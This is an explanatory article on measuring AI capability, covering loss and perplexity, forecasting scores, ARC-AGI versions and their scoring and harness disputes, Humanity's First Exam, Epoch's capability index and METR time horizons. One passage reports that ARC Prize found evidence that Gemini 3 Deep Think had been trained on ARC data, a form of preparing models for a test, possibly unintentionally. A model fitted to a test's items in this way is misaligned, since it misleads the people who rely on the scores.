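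Laws of this kind let a developer predict the loss of a large training run from much smaller ones. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But these laws don't predict what the model will be able to do. The small difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla came with a rise of about seven percentage points on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and that figure can't be derived from the formula.

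This gap between loss and ability matters again because of a November 2026 proposal. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to agree on safety limits. He published OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, another name for average log loss. The table adds two levels from the post, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

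| Log-perplexity | Model | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | productive step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| about 0.76 | a later model | solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | future models | further transformative abilities, not yet known |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual in the field, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 between the first and third rows. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he also does not know which abilities will appear next, and OpenAI may not be testing for them.

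### From loss to performance on tasks

Among finished models, those that predict text better also tend to score higher on tests. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues measured how well about 30 public language models compressed text from outside their training data, and compared this with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning. In each area, the correlation between bits per character (fewer bits mean better compression) and average score was about −0.95, a nearly linear relationship.

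Performance on individual tasks is harder to predict than average performance. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked at tasks one at a time and found that in only 39% of cases did performance follow a simple linear trend that a developer could extrapolate. In others it was noisy, jumped suddenly or got worse with scale, and apparently harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' result. A model's loss is a fairly good guide to its average score, at least among models like those they studied, but not a reliable guide to whether it will manage a particular task.

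Sudden jumps can arise from arithmetic alone, as with the ten-step job described earlier, and the same arithmetic can be written in terms of log loss. If a task has 20 such steps, and the model gets each one right with probability p, at a loss of ℓ nats per correct step, its chance of success is

$$p^{20} = e^{-20\ell}$$

| Chance of getting each step right | Loss per step (nats) | Chance of completing the task |
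|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 12% |
| 0.93 | 0.073 | 23% |
| 0.96 | 0.041 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 82% |

The accuracy of each step rises by the same amount from row to row, while success on the whole task nearly doubles each time. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) applied this kind of reasoning to arithmetic done by models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted only completely correct answers, the ability seemed to appear abruptly as the models grew. When they gave credit according to how many digits were wrong, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, came from two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

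For someone who needs the whole task done, the jump from 12% to 82% is real whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a developer might predict it by tracking the individual steps. The developer would have to know which steps make up the task and measure each one separately. The average loss over a large body of text neither identifies those steps nor measures them separately.

### What the average leaves out

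In a text of 1,000 tokens, there may be only ten that determine whether the answer is correct. If one model gives each of those ten a probability of 0.5, another gives each 0.99, and they predict the other 990 equally well, their average losses differ by less than 0.007 nats per token. A model could reduce its average loss by as much by getting slightly better at predicting punctuation. But if each model has to produce all ten tokens itself, the first will almost always fail and the second will usually succeed.

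Predicting text well is also different from being accurate, a point that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes to Google DeepMind researchers. If people often repeat a mistake, for instance, a good predictor of their writing will give it a high probability.

Most importantly, loss usually describes a model after pretraining, the stage at which it learns to predict a huge body of data. Developers then train the model further to make it better at tasks, which need not lower the loss. Letting a model reason in writing before it answers can also improve its performance without necessarily lowering the loss, as OpenAI's post acknowledges. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's graph showed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He attributes almost all of the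 company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to later training and the move to reasoning models, so judging by loss alone would have missed most of that progress. Epoch AI estimates, in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that GPT-5 even used less computing power for pretraining than its predecessor.

From GPT-5.3 onwards, OpenAI's loss began to fall again, and steeply. Part of the curve's shape may be an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern, and thezvi doubts it but accepts it is possible because OpenAI used a small amount of held-out data. A change of tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, could also distort the curve, because loss is measured per token. If a text takes 1,000 bits to encode, a model that reads it as 500 tokens has a loss of 2 bits per token, and one that reads it as 400 tokens has a loss of 2.5, though they predict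 the text equally well. OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. Measuring loss in bits per character would avoid the problem.

Comparing models from different companies is harder still. OpenAI's test data is a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and a model trained on similar code would have an advantage. Microsoft nevertheless ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, supports the initiative but says that the companies' scores are not directly comparable.

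### Forecasting real events

Testers can also measure how well a system predicts events rather than text. They might ask for the probability that a central bank will raise interest rates by a certain date, then score the forecast after that date. The correct answers cannot have leaked into the training data, because they do not exist when the system makes its forecast, and the score depends on what happens rather than on what people tend to write.

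The usual scoring rule comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For N yes-or-no questions it is

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where p is the forecast probability for question i and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The rule rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.25 by claiming 90%. Log loss has this property too, but it imposes an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who declares something impossible and turns out to be wrong, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

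Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute built ForecastBench, which regularly gives AI systems new questions and compares their forecasts with people's. Some questions come from prediction markets, where a system that sees the current price can do well by repeating it. Others are about how published statistics will change, which gives the system less to copy. Forecasting covers only part of what people mean by general intelligence, because someone else chooses the questions and decides what counts as an answer.

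In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, were still ahead of language models. Their difficulty-adjusted Brier score was 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. The best models had already overtaken the median member of the public. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and the other models of 2026, so they don't show whether superforecasters are still ahead.

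## Testing a system on set tasks against a human baseline

Neither log loss nor a forecasting record reveals which particular tasks a system can do. The direct way to find out is to set some tasks, mark the answers, and compare the marks with people's. Testers who want an informative result work roughly in this order:

1. Name the ability. "Reasoning" is too vague to test. "Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game without instructions" is specific enough for a critic to object that a task measures something else.
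2. Write tasks that need this ability and little else, and publish the rule for choosing them. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, rejected questions that leading models could already answer, so low first scores were partly built in. Google's Gemini 3 later reached 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.
3. Hold items out. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes a private set of questions that its makers use to check whether models have merely been fitted to the public ones.
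4. Test people under the same conditions, with the same information, tools and number of attempts.
5. Fix the harness before seeing any scores.
6. Repeat the runs. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that one agent scored 59.4% and 63.5% in two runs on the same games. The second run had extra features switched on, but with one run of each kind nobody can tell whether the features or luck produced the four points.
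7. Report cost and uncertainty with the score. Scale AI ranks one model above another only if their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

Much of this approach comes from the common task method, which spread through speech recognition research in the 1980s with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Rival teams received the same training data and the same definition of success, and a neutral body scored their programs on one hidden test set. This let the funders see small improvements from year to year. Competitions on the website Kaggle still follow this pattern. But the method only ranks competitors against one another, so testing for human-level ability requires adding a human baseline.

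### Why Chollet tests learning

The ARC-AGI series illustrates all of these steps. It began with François Chollet's 2019 argument about which ability to measure. He rejected skill at fixed tasks because developers can produce it by adding training data or building in their own knowledge. A program that stored a good move for every chess position it would ever meet would play superbly without working anything out, but it would be helpless if someone changed the rules. Its results would reflect the effort and intelligence of the people who compiled the moves.

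Chollet's formal measure puts the three parts of his definition of intelligence into a ratio. A system gets credit for reaching a given standard at a task in proportion to

$$\frac{GD}{P+E}$$

- GD is the generalisation difficulty, meaning how much of a good solution the training examples leave the system to work out.
- P stands for priors, meaning how much of the solution the system already had when it started.
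- E stands for experience, meaning how much relevant information it took in while learning.

A system that needs ten times as much built-in knowledge and practice to reach the same standard gets a tenth of the credit. The full measure averages this over many tasks and possible courses of training, weighting each task by how much it matters. Chollet defines the three quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can calculate exactly, and Legg and Hutter's Υ has the same limitation.

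The ARC tests are a practical substitute, designed to keep P and E small and roughly equal for everyone. The tasks draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes, that some things pursue goals, and that one shape can be inside another. They avoid language and cultural symbols, so a test-taker never needs to know what a key or a green light means. A test-taker who solves more tasks than another from the same few examples has presumably learned more from them.

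The weakness of this method is that a tester controls what a system sees during the test but not what its developer trained it on beforehand. Chollet therefore argues that a task should be new to the developer as well as to the system. Much of the history of the series consists of attempts to keep its tasks new to both.

### Three versions of the test

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
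| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | coloured grids of up to 30 × 30 cells | the same, with several rules to combine | turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid |
| What the test-taker sees | a few worked examples | a few worked examples | the game itself, without instructions |
| Typical human time | 30 seconds a task | 5 minutes a task | 7.4 minutes an attempt |

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's own paper on the third version of the benchmark, reports that 913 teams entered the first Kaggle contest on ARC-AGI-1, in 2020. It says the winner solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by brute force, trying huge numbers of small programs built from hand-written parts. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, but also that brute-force search could have reached 49% as early as 2020. A score near 50% was therefore weak evidence of efficient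 learning. ARC-AGI-2 was harder to solve by brute force, and the winners of the 2025 contest scored only 24.03%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

ARC-AGI-1 did detect one important change, the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Language models grew enormously for five years and still did badly on the test, but in late 2024 two of these reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o3, began to do well. ARC Prize reasonably regards this as a success for the test, since scores on most other benchmarks had been rising all along.

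Hiding the test tasks did not protect the benchmark well enough. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still included the correct ARC colours for 3 (green) and 6 (magenta). ARC Prize concluded that the model had been trained on a good deal of ARC data. A developer can prepare a model for the test without seeing the hidden tasks, by having a model generate millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning, until few of the hidden tasks are really new. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not.

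For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up a small game studio, which made 135 games. In one, cd82, the player must discover that one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and that the goal is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The designers compared games for novelty by checking whether one program that solved two games could be less than half as long as two separate programs. They also rejected levels that random play could beat more than once in 10,000 tries, though they were more lenient with first levels, which serve as tutorials.

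Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, which means that ARC Prize uses them to test companies' models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are for the Kaggle contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different in kind, so practising on the public games should help less. This secrecy also limits which games outside researchers can use. *Schema* (2026), for example, could test its agent only on the public games.

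### What the human baseline means

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. ARC Prize paid them at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They received the same prompt and list of available actions as the AI systems, played each game once, and did not know the study was related to AI. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two finished it.

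This is what the foundation means when it writes that humans can solve 100% of the games. It doesn't mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's records for the public games list 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten players of r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The hidden games are harder, so the proportion solved may well be lower. ARC Prize also used the same players to choose the games and to set the baseline, which creates a selection effect. With so few players per game, some games will have passed because two people happened to do well, and a fresh group would probably do slightly worse. ARC Prize could estimate this effect by testing new people on the finished set.

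### The action-efficiency score

The score for ARC-AGI-3, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many levels a system completes and how many actions it needs. An action is a move that affects the game, so thinking is free. For each level,

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

For a game with n levels, of which the system completes the first k,

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l \, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

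- a is the number of actions the system took on level l.
- h is the human baseline, the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. With an even number of people, it is the higher of the two middle values.
- S is the score for the level, which is 0 if the system did not complete it.
- E is the score for the game. Each level counts in proportion to its number, so level 6 has six times the weight of level 1. The first fraction is a ceiling, which stops very efficient play on early levels from making up for levels the system never finished.

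The final score is the average of E over all games. This version of the calculation follows ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The equation in the paper instead applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.

Suppose a system plays a game with six levels, weighted 1 to 6. It matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, needs twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and fails level 5. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. Its score for the game is therefore (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1)/21, or about 23%, although it completed two-thirds of the levels.

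ARC Prize's scoring was stricter in March, when the baseline was the second-best human player and, as The Decoder reported, a system earned nothing extra for beating it. ARC Prize changed both rules in April after finding that one lucky early choice could decide a level. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

A pseudonymous forum critic, momom2, calls the published contrast between humans at 100% and AI below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the authors chose their measure to produce the result. momom2 complains that squaring penalises anything below human efficiency, and that ARC Prize assigned people 100% by definition and never reported their average. The second complaint is justified. momom2 puts the average person between 40% and 80%, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game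 logs that the average tester scored 48%.

However, the low AI scores come mainly from failed levels, not from squaring. ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so every completed level earns at least 4%. A system that finished every level at that limit would score 4% overall, so one that scored 0.5% must have failed levels carrying at least seven-eighths of the total weight.

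### From launch to saturation

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. These are scores on the semi-private games:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | Standard | 0.20% |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| 1 May | Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard | 0.18% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
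| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

With the Provider Adapter harness, the test went from launch to saturation in a little over five months. ARC-AGI-1 had lasted about five years.

ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern in its results, in which a leading model that understands a game plays it about as efficiently as people do. The agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* fits this pattern. In the run that scored 59.4%, it completed 143 of the 183 public levels, and on the typical completed level it used 77% as many actions as the human baseline. Astra, with the Provider Adapter, averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline. Counting completed levels would now rank these systems almost as well as the full formula does.

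### The harness dispute

At launch, ARC Prize refused to report official scores for systems with custom harnesses, the software written around a model, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and exclude the programmer's. It had evidence that a score could reflect both. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. ARC Prize also published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

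ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, tries to explain the low scores using 160 recorded runs. It describes three common failures: models identified what a key did without working out what it was for, mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, and completed a level without learning the game. Opus 4.7 won one first level in 37 actions using the wrong theory that clicking teleported its character, then applied that theory to the second level and got stuck. GPT-5.5 tended to find the right idea and then drop it. In a game about reflections, it identified the mirror effect but kept considering whether the game was Frogger or Pong.

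OpenAI suspected that the harness was part of the problem. On 29 July it reported an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI changed two settings: it kept the private reasoning between actions, and it replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

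OpenAI was testing its own product on games that anyone could have trained on. But familiarity with the games should have raised both scores, so it doesn't explain why one was almost three times the other. The experiment also casts doubt on part of the May diagnosis, because a model that keeps reopening a question it has already answered may have lost its earlier reasoning. Opus 4.7's teleporting theory still looks like a real failure to learn, since the model had retained the theory.

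ARC Prize then tested Astra with both kinds of harness. The table gives Astra's score on the semi-private games and the cost of the run, to the nearest $100, at each level of reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model thinks before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
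| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The score depends heavily on reasoning effort with the Standard harness, but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. TNW points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The differences within the adapter column are too small to interpret, since one of the 55 games is worth up to 1.8 points and the gap between "high" and "max" is only 1.3. The 99.9% is also the best of six results, so it is a slightly high estimate of what another run would produce.

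Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra does twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness carries forward. ARC Prize does not say whether this is the cause.

More reasoning can also lower the cost of a run. The best Standard run cost a little over half as much as the one with no reasoning, presumably because a model that hasn't worked out the game plays for longer. Even so, the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

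The Standard harness is for comparing companies' models, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. If each company supplied its own harness, a difference between two scores might come from the software rather than the model. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to completing every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so the gap between Opus 5 and Astra's 99.9% should not all be credited to Astra.

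The Provider Adapter is meant to show what a model can do with its developer's own memory features. OpenAI argues that a test without these features measures a setup nobody uses, because it trains its models with them and ChatGPT uses them too. OpenAI also has a point about fairness to the machine, since ARC Prize's human testers could remember their reasoning from one key press to the next.

ARC Prize's original objection to harnesses barely applies to the adapter. The Duke researchers developed their harness on three of the test's own games, whereas the adapter uses retained reasoning and compaction, which are general features that any developer can use for any task. The objection applies better to a third setup that ARC Prize tried, in which Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting patrols. This is impressive,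 but the human testers had no computer to program, or even a notepad, so their baseline is not a fair comparison.

ARC Prize now reports and labels both scores. The adapter score is the fairer comparison with the human baseline, and the 37-point gap between them is a useful measure of how much Astra depends on retaining its own reasoning.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Someone who hands work to a system also needs to know whether it will succeed again on a slightly different version of the task. Google DeepMind released a benchmark for this on 24 November 2026, called Humanity's First Exam in contrast to Humanity's Last Exam. Its questions are elementary. One example in Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

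The exam has 544 prompts covering 20 basic capabilities. They form 136 families, each with four variations on a task. A model passes a family only if it answers all four variations correctly in repeated attempts. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, gives results for the best five of 18 models:

| Measure | Result for the top five |
|---|---|
| correct on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
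| family solved at least once in four attempts | 100% |
| family solved every time | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.6% |

If a model attempts each of the four variations four times, it must answer correctly all 16 times to pass a family. If its accuracy on each attempt is p and its errors are independent, it passes with probability p^16.

| Accuracy per attempt | Chance of 16 correct in a row |
|---|---|
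| 96% | 52% |
| 97% | 61% |
| 98% | 72% |
| 99.5% | 92% |

On this assumption, a model would need 99.5% accuracy to pass 92% of families. The real models pass far more families than the assumption predicts from their accuracy, so their errors cluster in particular families. Suppose that a model always answers correctly in 85% of families and is right 80% of the time in the other, harder families. Its overall accuracy is 97%, but it passes about 85% of families, close to the average for the top five. In those harder families, it would still answer almost any prompt correctly at least once in four attempts.

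Errors cluster because they have common causes. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, or miscounted objects. A model that has trouble counting overlapping shapes will have the same trouble with all four variations. Running a model several times and taking the most common answer works well against random slips, but much less well when the model tends to make the same mistake each time.

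Clustering also widens the margin of error, because the four prompts in a family provide less information than four unrelated prompts. DeepMind therefore calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole families. It draws 136 families at random, allowing repeats, calculates the score, and does this 10,000 times to see how much the score varies. For a model that passes 85.6% of families, the 95% interval extends about six percentage points either way. The exam can therefore distinguish the best of the top five models from the worst, but not two models three points apart.

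DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private to prevent models from being trained on the answers. It is also running a competition in which people submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. If future versions of the benchmark use these questions, their scores will understate how reliable models are on everyday questions in general, because the questions were chosen for having caused models to fail.

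People aren't perfectly consistent either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a study in which 70 people answered questions about everyday cause and effect and were later asked again the ones they had got wrong. Their answers were only moderately consistent between the two rounds, which suggests that some of the errors were lapses. Comparing a model that must be right 16 times with a person who answers once would therefore be unfair to the model. A proper human baseline for reliability would have people answer every variation as many times as the model does, with enough time between attempts that they don't remember their last answer.

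## Combining many tests into one measure of generality

By 2026 a leading model had results on dozens of benchmarks besides ARC-AGI-3. Few models have been tested on the same set, and the older benchmarks no longer separate the best models from the good ones. Researchers have tried several ways to summarize these results. Some researchers fit all the scores to a statistical scale, some convert them into hours of human work, and some add up the human abilities a system has. Google DeepMind's cognitive framework presents the results as a profile, with no total score.

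### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It borrows from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind, applies the idea to AI by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that model m should get on benchmark b:

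$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%.
- α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast scores rise as capability passes that point.

A program looks for the set of these values that best explains all the known scores at once, and Epoch publishes each model's average estimate with a 90% interval. Suppose one model has taken tests 1 and 2, and another has taken tests 2 and 3. Their scores on test 2 show which model is more capable, and this helps to show how hard tests 1 and 3 are. Epoch AI pointed out when it launched the index that, with enough overlaps, one can compare models that have no test in common.

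A benchmark's slope matters as much as its difficulty. In Epoch's example, the original ARC-AGI and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems) have the same difficulty, 145.4.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The slope also determines how much weight a benchmark gets. Near the middle of the curve, one extra ECI point raises a model's expected score by α/4 of the full score, which is 2 percentage points on WeirdML and about 5 on ARC-AGI. If chance can move either score by 10 percentage points, a WeirdML result locates a model to within about 5 ECI points and an ARC-AGI result to within about 2. Statistical weight depends on the inverse square of the error, so ARC-AGI counts for about seven times as much as WeirdML for a model in this range.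 ARC-AGI gets more weight because it separates these models better, not because anyone judged grid puzzles to be more important than machine learning.

This only partly avoids the dispute over weights that arose with universal intelligence, because Epoch still chooses the benchmarks. If it added twenty more coding tests, models that are good at coding would rise relative to the others. Epoch also publishes separate indices for some subjects, which show some of the differences that a single score leaves out. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160. It does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160, and less well in other subjects.

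ECI values are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models are meaningful, according to its *FAQ*. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, by the formula, if the best model scores 50% on a benchmark today, the best model a year later should score about 75% on a benchmark with a slope like WeirdML's and 95% on one with a slope like ARC-AGI's.

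This scale does not include a human level. Epoch AI notes that the index reflects how hard tasks are for AI systems, so a test that any child could pass is rated as difficult if models fail it. ECI scores can therefore be used to compare two models and to track how fast the leading models are improving, but not to measure how far any of them is from AGI.

### What a common factor shows

A single number is a fair summary only if scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, and they mostly do. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible. This sum accounted for about half of the variation,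 and every benchmark listed had a positive weight in it. In human intelligence tests, the corresponding component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation among people, and it is the usual statistical basis for g, the factor common to those tests.

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute found an even stronger pattern in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, where the first component accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. But he points out that models differ from human test-takers because developers build each one to improve on the last, so later models are better at everything than early ones.

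Progress over time can produce a common factor by itself. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 20, 50 and 80 on a French test and 30, 55 and 85 on a chess test. The correlation between the two sets of scores is above 0.99, even if the developer improved French and chess through separate training programmes.

Comparing models of about the same age reduces this problem. When Krakauer grouped his models by period, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks in the year to March 2024, but 64% after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. He thinks the models may have begun to specialise. But the 64% comes from only four models. Four models can vary in at most three independent ways, so the first component would have accounted for at least a third of the variation even if the scores had been random. Krakauer calls his results provisional, and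 they are too limited to show whether the common factor is weakening.

Epoch's post distinguishes two possible reasons for a common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

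A second, weaker component in Epoch's data slightly favours the contingent explanation. Models that rank high on it are good at multi-step tasks on computers and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics. The component was only borderline statistically significant, and the post presents it as a small piece of evidence.

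A rising ECI is a reason to expect improvement on tasks nobody has tested if the deep explanation is right, but mainly on tasks that developers have worked on if the contingent one is right. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual.

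### METR's time horizon

Hours of human work are easier to understand than points on an arbitrary scale. METR has skilled people do a collection of mostly software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model is predicted to succeed on half of its attempts. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes, because the horizon measures human working time.

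METR finds the horizon by fitting a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. It resembles the ECI formula, with the logarithm of human time in the place of difficulty:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the model's 50% horizon.
- β (beta) is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
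- P is the model's chance of completing the task.

METR's original figures for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, were 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two numbers are enough to recover the slope. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(289/27)} = \frac{1.386}{3.42} \approx 0.405$$

Each doubling of the task's length therefore multiplies the odds of success by e^−0.405, or about two-thirds, and the rest of the curve follows from this ratio.

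| Human time for the task | Opus 4.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 52 hours | 20% |

The top and bottom rows depend heavily on the curve's shape being right. Even so, the slope is surprisingly gentle. If the model had a constant risk of a fatal mistake for every minute of human work, as in a long job made of independent steps, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The actual 80% horizon was less than a third of that. Opus 4.5 failed at more short tasks than a constant risk would predict, and the fitted curve also gives it a better chance on very long ones. The most likely explanation is that tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. The errors in Google DeepMind's test of elementary questions cluster in a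 similar way.

The headline figure therefore greatly overstates what models can do for someone who needs reliable work. Opus 4.5 reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about half an hour or less. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the best models' horizons have been doubling roughly every four months. The 80% horizon was 3.42 doublings behind the 50% horizon, so at that pace, and if the slope stays the same, models would take about 14 months to become 80% reliable at tasks they could previously do half the time.

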